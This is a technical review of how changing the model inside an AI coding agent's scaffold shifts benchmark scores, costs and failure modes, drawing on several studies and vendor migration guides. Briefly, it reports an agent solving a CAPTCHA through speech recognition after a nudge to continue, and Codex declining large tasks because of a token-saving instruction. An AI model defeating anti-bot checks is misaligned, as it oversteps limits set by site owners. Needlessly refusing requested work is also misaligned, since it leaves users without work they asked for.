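| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% | Not tested |
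| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% | Not tested |

Claude beat GPT by 7.9 points in OpenHands but trailed it by 30.2 points in Pi. A team that chose between the two models using only one of these scaffolds would have picked the worse model for the other.

With 63 tasks, each score has a standard error of up to about 6 points, from √(p(1 − p)/63). Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could easily be chance, but GPT's 19-task lead in Pi is very unlikely to be. Even if Claude's lead is chance, moving from OpenHands to Pi clearly helped GPT relative to Claude.

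Moving from OpenHands to Pi also favoured GPT on the other two benchmarks. On TUA-Bench, which has 120 general terminal tasks, Claude led by 4.2 points in OpenHands and trailed by 7.2 in Pi. On ALE-CLI, which has 99 tasks from professional work, GPT led by 0.7 points in OpenHands and 8.2 in Pi. The shift towards GPT was therefore 11.4 points on TUA-Bench and 7.5 on ALE-CLI, compared with 38.1 on the first benchmark. An operator who measured the interaction between model and scaffold on one kind of task could have predicted its direction on the others, but not its size.

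A vendor's own scaffold was usually a reasonable choice for its model, but often not the best one. Claude scored highest with Claude Code on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but scored 7.9 points lower with it than with OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 4. GPT never scored highest with Codex, though it was at most 4.8 points below its best score. Most of these differences are within the margin of error. DeepSeek V4 Pro had its best score with DeepSeek Harness on Terminal-Bench 4, but its worst scores with it on the other two benchmarks. Choosing the native scaffold after a swap avoids the worst pairings for Claude and GPT, but it isn't a dependable rule.

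Costs changed as much as scores did. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it made more than four times as many model calls and scored lower. Switching from GPT to Claude in Pi would raise the cost to $20.28 per task and halve the share of tasks solved. In OpenHands, Claude cost about $12.93 per task and solved nearly twice as many tasks as it did in Pi.

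### A swap worked from the grid

Suppose an agent runs Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands, and its operator replaces Claude with Kimi K3 to save money. The grid gives three relevant results:

```
Claude Opus 5 in OpenHands    36 of 63 tasks    57.14%
Kimi K3 in OpenHands           7 of 63 tasks    11.11%
Kimi K3 in openJiuwen         18 of 63 tasks    28.57%
```

The swap lowers the score by 46.03 points. Moving Kimi to openJiuwen recovers 17.46 of them, or 38% of the loss. The remaining 28.57 points are the gap between the models when each uses the best scaffold tested.

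openJiuwen might simply be the better scaffold for everyone, in which case the 17.46 points would have nothing to do with fit. Claude's scores rule this out, because Claude falls from 57.14% in OpenHands to 41.27% in openJiuwen. The same change of scaffold adds 17.46 points for one model and removes 15.87 for the other.

Kimi costs less than Claude per task but more per solved task. Total cost divided by the number of tasks solved is about $23 for Claude in OpenHands, $79 for Kimi in OpenHands and $42 for Kimi in openJiuwen. Monitoring spending alone would therefore make the swap look successful.

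The exact figures deserve little weight. If the scores were independent, the 95% range for the 17.46 points would run from about 4 to 31. Li and colleagues counted one run per task and did not measure variation between runs. The calculation also uses Kimi's best scaffold, chosen after the scores were known. If all four scaffolds had suited Kimi equally well, the highest of the four scores would still exceed the true rate by about 5 points on average.

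Other results suggest that openJiuwen's advantage is more than luck. Kimi scored highest with openJiuwen on all three benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 4, openJiuwen did better than the next-best scaffold on eight tasks, worse on one, and the same on 54. An operator who chose a scaffold from this table should still expect a smaller gain on new tasks than the table shows.

A scaffold can hide an improvement from a model swap. Replacing Claude with GPT in OpenHands lowers the score from 57.1% to 49.2%, but GPT in Pi scores 60.3%, at about a third of the original agent's cost per task. Although the difference between 57.1% and 60.3% is too small to prove that GPT is better, an operator who tested GPT only in OpenHands would have concluded that it was worse.

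### How scaffolds help models recover from errors

Li and colleagues read ten pairs of runs to find out why the same model did well in one scaffold and badly in another. In each pair, one model attempted the same task in OpenHands and in Pi. They recorded 192 moments when something had visibly failed and the model could act on it. The model itself started the response in 180 of them. In 133 cases it diagnosed the fault or made a targeted patch, and this worked 116 times. Switching to a different strategy worked all 16 times it was tried.

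All five models could therefore repair many of their own mistakes if the mistakes were reported to them. Recovery often depended on whether the scaffold returned the failure in a usable form. In the 48 runs where OpenHands stopped Kimi for repeating a malformed edit, the model could not try anything else.

Pi has a different weakness. Its shell has no default time limit, so a command that never finishes blocks the agent until the whole task times out. This happened in 34 runs on Terminal-Bench 4 and TUA-Bench. In one of them, Kimi had to move a text box in an image and started the image editor GIMP without telling it to quit. GIMP kept waiting for input, which blocked Pi until the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no file. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but the shell stopped waiting after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out the cause, found that GIMP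 had already written the image, checked it and passed. The finished image was partly luck, as Li and colleagues point out, but in Pi, Kimi had no chance to look for one.

GPT avoids much of this trouble because it sets its own time limit on more than half of its shell commands in Pi. A developer who tested Pi only with GPT might never notice that Pi has no default time limit. The agent would work well until the developer switched to a model that left the time limits out.

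Scaffolds also differ in what they do when a reply reaches its maximum length. Pi ends the run, while openJiuwen prompts the model to continue from its partial reasoning. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero.

Some of the measured "fit" has little to do with the model. Connection errors with the provider cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 runs in Pi on Terminal-Bench 4. Li and colleagues counted these runs as failures, reasoning that a good scaffold should survive such errors. That is reasonable for comparing products, but Kimi's low score in Pi therefore partly reflects network trouble on particular days.

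A higher score can also come from behaviour that an operator would not want. In one task, GPT encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out. In all three scaffolds that Li and colleagues compared on this task, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Pi and DeepSeek Harness then ended the run with a score of zero. openJiuwen automatically sent a generic reminder to keep working, which led GPT to install speech-recognition software, solve the audio version and earn full marks. A swap can therefore change how an agent treats limits as well as how many tasks it finishes.

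### One scaffold adapted to seven model families

Results from Amazon Web Services suggest that the problem is more manageable. Gupta and colleagues tested whether their scaffold, Simple Strands Agent, could match the scores that vendors and benchmark operators had published for 38 models from seven families. They ran each model five times on each benchmark and computed a 95% confidence interval. Of 66 published scores, 44 fell inside the interval and 17 fell below it, so the scaffold matched or exceeded 61. The comparison was demanding because the vendors had presumably chosen scaffolds that suited their models.

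Four of the five misses came from SWE-Bench-Pro, a set of software repair tasks whose public test environments contain future versions of the code. A model that finds them can copy the solution, and Gupta and colleagues estimate that this raises some scores by up to 6.9%. The few misses may therefore be weak evidence about the scaffold. The matches are also approximate. On Terminal-Bench 2, with 445 attempts per model, the interval extends roughly 4 points on either side, so a loss of 2 or 3 points would still count as a match.

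Most of the design is the same for every model. The scaffold returns each command's exit code, output and error text. It usually returns partial output after a timeout, which would have helped in the GIMP case. It cuts long outputs in the middle to keep the final test results. After each successful edit, it shows the model exactly what changed.

It still needed some adjustments for individual families, including the ones for Claude and Grok mentioned earlier:

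| Family | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| Claude | A numerical target, such as making 50 or more tool calls |
| Gemini | A general instruction to use tools as much as possible |
| Grok | The same general instruction, and for Grok-4.20, separate viewing and editing tools and no line numbers |
| GPT | File edits through a patch command in the format these models prefer |

An engineer could make these small changes in an afternoon once the right ones were known. Finding them presumably took longer, and Amazon's team had the means to run about 154,000 attempts. The team clearly tried some mismatched settings, since it describes the empty calls that Gemini and Grok made when given Claude's numerical target, but it doesn't report how many points were lost to such mismatches. The study therefore can't show how much a model swap would lower scores if nobody changed the settings.

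This study doesn't contradict the grid of results from Li and colleagues, who used scaffolds as shipped. Together, the two studies suggest that interactions between models and scaffolds can be large when nobody adjusts the scaffold, as with an unmaintained agent, and that someone who understands both can remove most of the loss.

### The same swap in different scaffolds

Two larger experiments show that swapping the model can have uneven effects. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) crossed four models with four scaffolds on up to six benchmarks and repeated every task four times. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks, once each, and gave credit for each completed part of a task.

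The table below treats pairs of models from the three grids as swaps and compares the change in score in two scaffolds. The first four rows are among the most extreme cases, and the last is more typical.

| Source | Swap | Change in one scaffold | Change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | Claude Opus 5 to GPT-6 Astra | OpenHands: −7.9 | Pi: +30.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench | DeepSeek V4 Flash to MiniMax M3 | Codex: −5.6 | OpenCode: +30.6 |
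| Zhang and colleagues, ClawMark | MiniMax M3 to Kimi K2.7 | Codex: −46.5 | OpenCode: +0.7 |
| Yao and colleagues | GLM-5.3-Flash to Qwen3.8-27B | Goose: −43.9 | OpenCode: −4.4 |
| Yao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash to DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenClaw: −2.4 | Claude Code: +3.9 |

Kimi's collapse in Codex on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that spans several simulated days, would be hard to notice without grading the output. All 400 runs ended normally and produced gradable output, but the average score was 12.0 out of 100. In OpenCode, only 88% of runs ended normally, yet the average score was 70.4. An operator who compared the two scaffolds only by how often runs finish without an error would therefore choose Codex.

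Zhang and colleagues looked for runs in which the model planned an action in its reasoning and then sent neither a tool call nor any text. This happened in 40.5% of Kimi's runs in Pi, where Kimi also scored about 12, and in 6.75% of its runs in Codex. But the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so this fault can't be the main cause of the collapse, which remains mostly unexplained.

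The cause of Qwen's trouble in Goose is clearer. Yao and colleagues inspected 261 of its runs and found 69 calls to tools that Goose doesn't have. All but one were attempts to read a file with a tool called `read` or `read_file`. In Goose, models are meant to read text files through the shell, and the other models did so. OpenCode has the tool that Qwen tried to use, and Qwen made no calls to missing tools there. The missing tool explains only part of the trouble, since these calls occurred on just 33 tasks. In several runs, Qwen recovered access to its files but then kept reconsidering its plan and never wrote the required output.

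Such failures are a strong reason to test a new model in the actual scaffold, but a weaker reason to look for the best scaffold for each model. Yao and colleagues tested the second idea by choosing a scaffold for each model on one set of tasks and scoring the choice on different tasks. Compared with using a single shared scaffold, this raised the share of fully completed tasks by about 2.6 points and left the average score practically unchanged. Much of the apparent benefit of matching scaffolds to models thus disappears when the choice is scored on separate tasks.

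Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar result in another way. For each of three models, they picked the scaffold that had worked best for the other two, which was OpenCode every time. OpenCode was also the best scaffold for MiniMax and Kimi, and only slightly worse than Codex for Qwen. A scaffold that has worked with several models is therefore probably a safer choice for the next one than a scaffold that has excelled with one. However, the comparison covered only three models, and Codex beat OpenCode for all of them on LOCA-Bench, a test of planning with long inputs. With MiniMax, Codex scored 87% and OpenCode 21%.

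### Small differences in success, large differences in cost

In some experiments, the scaffold hardly affects the success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev) ran two models in Goose, OpenCode and the OpenHands software kit on 50 command-line tasks. For either model, the scaffolds' success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. An experiment with 50 tasks could easily miss a difference of several points, but one as large as Kimi's on ClawMark would have been obvious.

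The number of tokens used per solved task, however, differed by a factor of up to 40. Each scaffold also failed in its own characteristic way with both models. For example, runs in OpenCode tended to idle until time ran out, and runs in OpenHands often reached the turn limit. These faults come from the scaffold rather than from its pairing with a particular model, so swapping one of the two models for the other would neither cause nor fix them.

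Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models in a general-purpose scaffold and usually in a specialised one too. They found that some effects of changing the scaffold were general and others depended on the model. On a scientific programming benchmark, the specialised scaffold made models cheaper and more accurate. On GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tool use, switching to a specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others. In the strongest cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price.

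They also estimated that scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance than models do, after accounting for the benchmark and the price. *How good is your harness?*, a statistical analysis of scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, found that choosing the best scaffold improves scores about as much as choosing the best model, and that some scaffolds work better with particular models.

Such comparisons depend heavily on which models and scaffolds are included. Scaffolds would appear to matter far more in a sample of ten similarly able models and one badly broken scaffold than in a sample of similar scaffolds and a mix of old and new models. Most of the leaderboard's specialised scaffolds also ran on only one benchmark, so the analysis can't fully separate a scaffold's effect from that of the tasks it was built for. The results are good evidence that scaffolds matter, but a team planning to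 swap models can't use them to predict how much performance it will lose.

### Scaffold effects and model strength

If better models depend less on their scaffolds, the problem should fade as models improve. The evidence supports this for some kinds of work.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Mini-SWE-agent offers little beyond a command line, while OpenCode has more tools and manages context in more elaborate ways. On 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 percentage points for Qwen3-Max to 2.7 for the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. The pattern was less regular for DeepSeek. OpenCode barely helped the oldest model and helped the middle ones more, but the newest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent.

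With 300 tasks, a drop from 6 points to 2.7 could be noise. Hu and colleagues cite public results on SWE-bench Verified that show a larger drop. OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet.

The pattern reversed on open-ended work. In ProgramBench, an agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one, and in GitTaskBench, it does varied jobs using existing code repositories. On both, OpenCode helped the newer models more consistently than the older ones. On the full set of 200 ProgramBench tasks, it raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain level of ability to use a complicated scaffold well, and that vendors may have trained their models specifically on repair tasks.

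Part of the disagreement may come from measuring effects in percentage points. Suppose a better scaffold doubles a model's odds of success on any task:

| Success rate in the poorer scaffold | Success rate in the better scaffold | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 points |

As models improve, the same benefit first appears to grow and later to shrink. On hard benchmarks, current models may still be in the growing phase. This effect can't fully explain the smaller gains on repair tasks, because those gains also shrank when measured in odds. OpenHands multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.3 for Claude 4 Sonnet. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained almost nothing from OpenCode on SWE-bench Pro, although its score was far from perfect.

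Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76. But the variation is larger when only fully completed tasks count. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in their grid, had nearly the same average score in most scaffolds, yet the share of tasks it fully completed ranged from 23% in Claude Code to 32% in Hermes. This share is probably the more relevant measure for an agent whose output nobody corrects.

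With very small models, whether the agent produces any of the required files can depend on the scaffold. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in five scaffolds on 18 tasks. Of 357 usable runs, 127 produced none of the required files, and 85 of those 127 exited normally. The share of runs with none of these files ranged from 6% in Mingbird to 69% in mini-SWE-agent. Mingbird had the highest average score at every model size, which is less surprising given that Wang and Huang designed it for small models and tested it on their own tasks.

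Wang and Huang could not determine whether the scaffold matters more or less as models grow, because the trend changed direction depending on which scaffolds and models they included. They also cite an experiment by Starace in which the most capable of five models gained the most from a better scaffold on the harder questions of GAIA, contrary to Starace's preregistered prediction.

In the grid from Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had the widest spread across the four shared scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 4, at 27 points, even though only GPT-6 Astra had a higher average. This is another reason not to rely on a model's strength alone. When models are swapped, strength seems to offer some protection on familiar, well-defined tasks and much less on long or open-ended ones.

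### Why the effect sizes differ

How much each study adapted its scaffolds to the models explains a good part of the difference in results. Amazon's team adjusted its scaffold to each model family and reached nearly all the published scores. Li, Zhang and Yao and their colleagues mostly used default settings and found much larger losses in some pairings of model and scaffold. Studies of maintained agents should therefore find smaller effects than studies of off-the-shelf scaffolds.

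The losses are also concentrated in a few pairings. In the grid from Yao and colleagues, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten models, and by 39.2 for Qwen. A small study may include no pairing like Qwen with Goose, in which case scaffolds will seem hardly to matter. If a small grid does include one, the average effect looks large. An operator who makes a single swap has a fairly good chance of a modest change and a smaller chance of a severe loss.

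Noise makes the spread look larger too. If four scaffolds were equally good for a model that solves about half of 63 tasks, the highest and lowest of four independent scores would differ by about 13 points on average. Using the same tasks in every scaffold reduces this gap somewhat. The 11-point spreads for GPT and GLM on Terminal-Bench 4 may therefore be mostly noise, while Claude's 27-point spread probably reflects a real difference between scaffolds.

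Repeated runs can differ a lot. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, MiniMax in OpenCode solved 62.8% of SWE-bench tasks in an average run, but 82.2% at least once in four runs. Infrastructure adds further variation. Gupta and colleagues report that server speed, memory limits and time limits could each change scores on Terminal-Bench 2 by 5 to 10 points. A team that changes its model and its host at the same time could mistake the effect of a slower server for a poor fit between model and scaffold.

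## Reports from deployed agents after a model change

People who maintain working agents encounter conditions that benchmarks seldom reproduce, such as long conversations, half-finished projects and files of conflicting instructions. This makes their reports useful, but the reports are also harder to check. Companies choose which cases to publish and often score them on private tests, and many sell the agent or model they describe.

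Nearly all of these reports concern coding agents. The Amazon catalogue system described earlier is not a coding agent, but it doesn't run a long loop of tool calls, so its migration provides little evidence of how other kinds of agents would fare.

The problem predates most current agents. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They sent the model's answers to programming problems directly to an automatic judge. The share it accepted fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version wrapped its code in Markdown markers, which chat windows use to display code. The markers made even correct code unusable in this test. Software that removed them would have recovered many of the answers.

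### Cursor's tuning of each model

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and its users can choose among models from several vendors. Its developers therefore have to adapt their scaffold each time they add a model. Heule and Katz report in *Continually improving our agent harness* that this takes weeks. The team gets early access to a new model, starts from the scaffold of the closest existing model, and runs tests to find where the new one makes mistakes. Colleagues also use the model in their own work and report problems. The team adjusts the scaffold and repeats the process until it is satisfied.

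Heule and Katz say the same model becomes noticeably faster and smarter in the tuned scaffold. They give no scores from before and after tuning, so readers can't tell how large the transfer gap is. Still, a company with a commercial interest in good results considers the tuning worth several weeks for each model.

Cursor gives each model the edit format that model was trained on, so OpenAI's models get patches and Anthropic's get string replacement. Heule and Katz say either kind of model can use either format, but a model given the unfamiliar one uses more reasoning tokens and makes more mistakes. This is milder than the near-total failures in some of the edit-format experiments, perhaps because Cursor mostly offers large, recent models.

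The prompts also differ by vendor and sometimes by model version. Heule and Katz find that OpenAI's models follow instructions more literally, while Claude handles imprecise ones better. If they are right, a loosely worded prompt that works with Claude could work less well after a switch to GPT.

Some of the tuning involves removing parts of the scaffold. In late 2024, Cursor's scaffold showed the model any code-checker errors after every edit, expanded file reads that covered too few lines, and capped the number of tool calls per turn. It also put a map of the project's folders and selected code snippets into the prompt. Cursor has since removed most of this because newer models are better at finding the information they need.

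### Changes for OpenAI's Codex models

*Improving Cursor's agent for OpenAI Codex models* (Cursor, 2025) describes one of these adaptations in more detail, the move to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which belongs to a series that OpenAI trains specifically for coding agents. OpenAI helped Cursor align its tools and prompts with those of the Codex command-line agent.

Codex models train with few tools and learn to do most of their work through the shell. In Cursor, they sometimes made difficult edits with a short Python script instead of the edit tool. Cursor considers this less safe and less convenient for the user, so it renamed its tools to resemble the equivalent shell commands and told the model to use a tool whenever one existed for the job.

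Another tool lists warnings from automatic code checkers. Defining the tool was not enough to get Codex to call it, so Cursor had to add an explicit instruction to check the edited files after any substantial change. Without that instruction, the agent would have skipped a useful check without producing an error.

Cursor also found that instructions unrelated to programming could affect the code. Codex models couldn't send ordinary messages to the user until the end of a turn, so Cursor deleted the prompt's instructions about communicating mid-turn. The final code improved, though Cursor doesn't say by how much. Irrelevant instructions may take up some of the model's attention.

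An instruction in the system prompt to save tokens caused a more obvious failure. Codex became less likely to take on ambitious tasks and sometimes stopped with a message that it wasn't supposed to waste tokens. Cursor attributes this to OpenAI's training, which teaches models to rank the system prompt above the user's messages, so the instruction could outweigh a user's request for a large piece of work. Cursor doesn't say whether other models had worked well under the same instruction, so the instruction may have been bad for any model.

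### The cost of losing earlier reasoning

GPT-5-Codex performed 30% worse on Cursor's private benchmark when Cursor removed its reasoning traces, the earlier reasoning that a scaffold sends back to the model between tool calls. According to Cursor, a model without its traces often loses track of subgoals, calls tools in the wrong order, or works out the same steps again.

Cursor contrasts this with a 3% loss that OpenAI observed for GPT-5 on SWE-bench. A developer whose scaffold dropped the traces might barely notice the effect with GPT-5, then lose much more performance after switching to GPT-5-Codex.

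The two figures come from different models, benchmarks and scaffolds, so the comparison can't show that the model alone caused the difference. Cursor also doesn't say whether its 30% drop is relative or in percentage points. For an agent that completes 60 of 100 tasks, a relative drop would leave 42 and a drop of 30 points would leave 30. Either would be serious, and Cursor added an alert for missing traces.

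OpenAI has since restricted tool calling through Chat Completions, which is one way this can happen. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra can call tools only through the newer Responses interface, which can carry reasoning between requests. An agent that still calls tools through Chat Completions presumably fails with an error when it moves to one of these models, and an error is easier to notice than a loss of quality.

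### Invented fields in Pi's edit tool

The coding agent Pi ran into trouble when its users moved to newer models from the same vendor. Pi exists partly because of an earlier compatibility problem. In *What I learned building an opinionated and minimal coding agent*, Pi's creator, Zechner (2025), says self-hosted models usually worked badly in existing agents such as OpenCode, especially when calling tools. He blames shared libraries that connect agents to many vendors' models, though he doesn't know exactly why these libraries fail.

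Pi's edit tool replaces exact strings, and one call can contain several replacements in a nested list. In March 2026, Pi made the nested list the only accepted form because, according to its *Changelog*, models had been mixing up the forms for single and multiple edits and sending invalid calls.

By July, Ronacher was investigating a different error in the same list. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes added fields that Pi's schema did not contain:

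```
Valid call
{"path": "shop.js",
 "edits": [{"oldText": "price - 5", "newText": "price + 5"}]}

Call with an invented field
{"path": "shop.js",
 "edits": [{"oldText": "price - 5", "newText": "price + 5",
            "requireUnique": true}]}
```

The extra field's name varied between attempts and included `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes`, `cost` and `newText2`. In the invalid calls Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct down to the byte, but Pi rejected the calls because of the extra field and prompted the model to retry. None of the older Claude models had this problem, and neither did the Codex models he tested.

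A fresh request to edit a file never triggered the error. It appeared only in some conversations where the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and then written an edit of several lines. Ronacher needed another user's saved session to reproduce it. When he continued that session with Opus 4.8, about 20% of attempts failed. Removing the model's earlier reasoning from the history halved the failure rate, and strict mode eliminated the failures.

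The 20% figure comes from one session that Ronacher chose because it showed the fault, so it isn't an estimate of how often Pi fails in general. He also doesn't say how many attempts he made. The strict-mode result is still more convincing, because blocking undeclared fields should prevent this error.

The effect of removing earlier reasoning is harder to interpret because it reduced malformed edits in Pi but badly hurt GPT-5-Codex's performance in Cursor. Ronacher counted invalid calls and Cursor measured overall performance, so both results could hold for the same model. For example, Opus might make fewer malformed edits without its earlier reasoning but also plan less well.

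### Ronacher's explanation and Pi's fix

Ronacher suspects that training is the cause. Claude Code has a flat edit tool with an old string, a new string and an optional flag for replacing every occurrence. Ronacher examined Claude Code's code and found that it also tolerates errors by accepting alternative names for parameters, repairing broken characters and silently discarding fields it doesn't recognise. If Anthropic trains its models in Claude Code or something like it, a model that adds a stray field to a call still completes the task and earns the reward, so training would do little to discourage stray fields.

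He offers a more specific guess about where the extra fields come from. They appear after the model has finished a long piece of replacement text and must either close the object or continue it. A model familiar with Claude Code may have learned that an optional field can follow at this point. Pi's schema has no such field, so the model makes up a different plausible name each time.

This explanation fits what Ronacher saw, including the variety of names. It also agrees with the ALFWorld experiments, in which some trained agents invented tool names after their tools changed. But he can't see how Anthropic trains its models, and he presents the idea as a hypothesis. The nested list might instead be difficult for these models because they apparently have to write it as JSON inside a text parameter. One test would be to keep Pi's nested list but use Claude Code's field names and its optional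 flag. If the model then used the real flag and stopped inventing others, his explanation would be considerably stronger.

Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. Pi's developers fixed the problem themselves in a later release, which accepts edits with extra fields instead of rejecting them. Claude Code tolerates the same kind of error.

Ignoring extra fields saves a retry and is harmless when the fields are meaningless, but it could cause a silent failure if the model put something important in them. In one of Ronacher's examples, the model added empty `oldText2` and `newText2` fields. If it had filled them with a second replacement, a scaffold that ignored them would have made only the first edit and reported success. The scaffold could reduce this risk by listing the ignored fields in the tool's result.

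Simon Willison, commenting on Ronacher's post, asked whether independent agents should include several edit tools and choose the best one for each model. Cursor already does this. For a small project, supporting several tools means more code to maintain and another set of tests for each new model family.

### Old instructions that vendors advise removing

OpenAI and Anthropic both tell developers to revise prompts they wrote for earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* warns that old prompts often describe the process in too much detail, because earlier models needed help to stay on track. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says old prompts are holding GPT-5.5 back*, the guide advises developers to start again from the smallest prompt that still works.

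This seems to conflict with *Upgrading to GPT-5.5*, in which OpenAI recommends making as few prompt edits as possible. A developer can follow both recommendations by testing the old prompt first and then comparing it with a minimal one. A developer who follows only the upgrade instructions may get a working agent but never learn whether a shorter prompt would have worked better.

Anthropic often gives advice about single instructions. Its *Migration guide* covers the move to Claude Opus 5, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* covers two newer models. Smithery's *claude opus 4 5 migration* is a third-party copy of Anthropic's earlier instructions for Claude Opus 4.5. The table combines examples from these and from OpenAI's guides. "Effort" is a setting for how much the model reasons, and "skills" are instruction files an agent loads for particular kinds of work.

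| New model | Inherited instruction | Likely effect | Vendor's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | "CRITICAL" or "You MUST" before a tool's name | Too many tool calls | Use milder wording |
| Claude Opus 5 | Check your work before finishing | Excessive checking | Delete it |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Answer without deliberating | No longer prevents reasoning at medium effort or above | Delete it and lower the effort |
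| GPT-5.5 | Detailed steps for doing the task | Mechanical answers and a narrower search for solutions | Describe the desired result |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unclear or conflicting rules in skills and project files | Stops early or asks for permission | Review the files and say which rules take priority |

Most of these instructions fixed a real weakness in earlier models. Developers wrote emphatic reminders because those models failed to call their tools, but the same reminders can make a model that follows instructions more closely call its tools too often. Smithery's copy recommends softening the wording only if a user reports this problem, which suggests that the old wording often does no harm.

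Telling a model to answer directly can cause a failure that looks unrelated to the prompt. Suppose an application gives this instruction and sets a low output limit. Claude Fable 5.1 usually does so and replies within the limit. At medium effort or above, Fable 5.2 reasons anyway, and because its reasoning counts towards the limit, it can run out before writing any text.

Vendors' models also change in different directions. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5 delegates to subagents (copies of an agent that take on part of a job) more readily than earlier models, and it recommends limiting this. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra may delegate less often than developers want, and it supplies a prompt to encourage delegation. A scaffold with OpenAI's prompt would probably start too many subagents after a switch to Opus 5, and one with Anthropic's limits might keep Astra from delegating at all.

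Astra is also more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could change the result. This may suit a user who is watching the screen, but in a scheduled job with nobody to answer, the agent would stop.

Vendors can observe a model across far more applications than any outside developer can, which gives these guides an advantage. But vendors rarely publish the measurements behind a recommendation, and they benefit when customers move to newer models. Both vendors also provide instructions that their own coding agents can follow to carry out a migration, but neither reports how often the migrated applications work as well as before.

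### How much a shorter prompt helps

Thariq Shihipar reports in Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

Many of the deleted rules had prevented mistakes by older models. One told Claude to write no code comments by default, and never one longer than a short line. This was sometimes wrong, for example in complicated code, but older models wrote so many incorrect comments that Anthropic accepted this. The replacement tells Claude to match the surrounding code. Anthropic also found requests in which its system prompt, the user and a skill gave contradictory instructions about comments. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to think more carefully.

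The result is weaker evidence for a transfer gap than it may seem. "No measurable loss" means the newer models scored about the same with the old prompt as with the new one, so the old instructions were unnecessary and used extra tokens but apparently didn't lower the scores. They may have caused problems that the evaluations don't measure, such as annoying comments. Still, a developer who keeps the old prompt after upgrading might lose less than the vendors' warnings suggest.

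The shorter prompt may not suit other models. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* counted the words in the prompts Claude Code gives different models. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.8 had shrunk from 2,686 words to 830 with the memory feature on, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still received their full 2,094-word prompts. Anthropic evidently expects the smaller models to need the old rules. A developer who copies the short prompt into another agent and later switches to Haiku to save money would run Haiku without those rules and get no warning.

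### Changing models in mid-conversation

A model swapped in between jobs starts with a clean history, but Cursor also lets users switch models during a conversation. Cursor then loads the new model's prompt and tools, but the history still contains the old model's tool calls. Heule and Katz say the new model may try to call tools that appear in this history but that it doesn't have. Cursor therefore adds an instruction explaining that another model did the earlier work and warning against calling those tools.

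Switching models mid-conversation also costs money, because vendors charge less for text that a model has recently processed and cached, and each cache works for only one model. Fable 5.2 input costs $8 per million tokens ordinarily and $0.20 when cached. After a switch to this model, reading a 200,000-token history would cost $1.60 on the first turn, compared with $0.04 if it were already cached. Cursor has tried replacing the history with a summary, which reduces the cost but can lose important details of a complex task. Heule and Katz recommend staying with one model for a whole conversation unless there is a reason to change. When a user wants another model, a subagent with a fresh history avoids many of these problems.

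Switching models can discard reasoning traces, depending on the direction of the switch. On Anthropic's own interface, Fable 5.2 can read the reasoning of Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, but neither of them can read Fable 5.2's. As with Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's server drops any reasoning the new model can't read and raises no error. Developers can turn on a field in the reply that lists what the server removed. Otherwise, the only signs may be a slower, more expensive turn and perhaps a worse plan.

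Some switches happen automatically. A developer can set Anthropic's server to retry a request on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5 if a safety filter declines it on Fable 5.2. The replacement model then works without Fable's reasoning. Opus 4.8, one of the models that invented fields in Pi, could therefore start making edits halfway through a job in a scaffold tested only with Fable 5.2.

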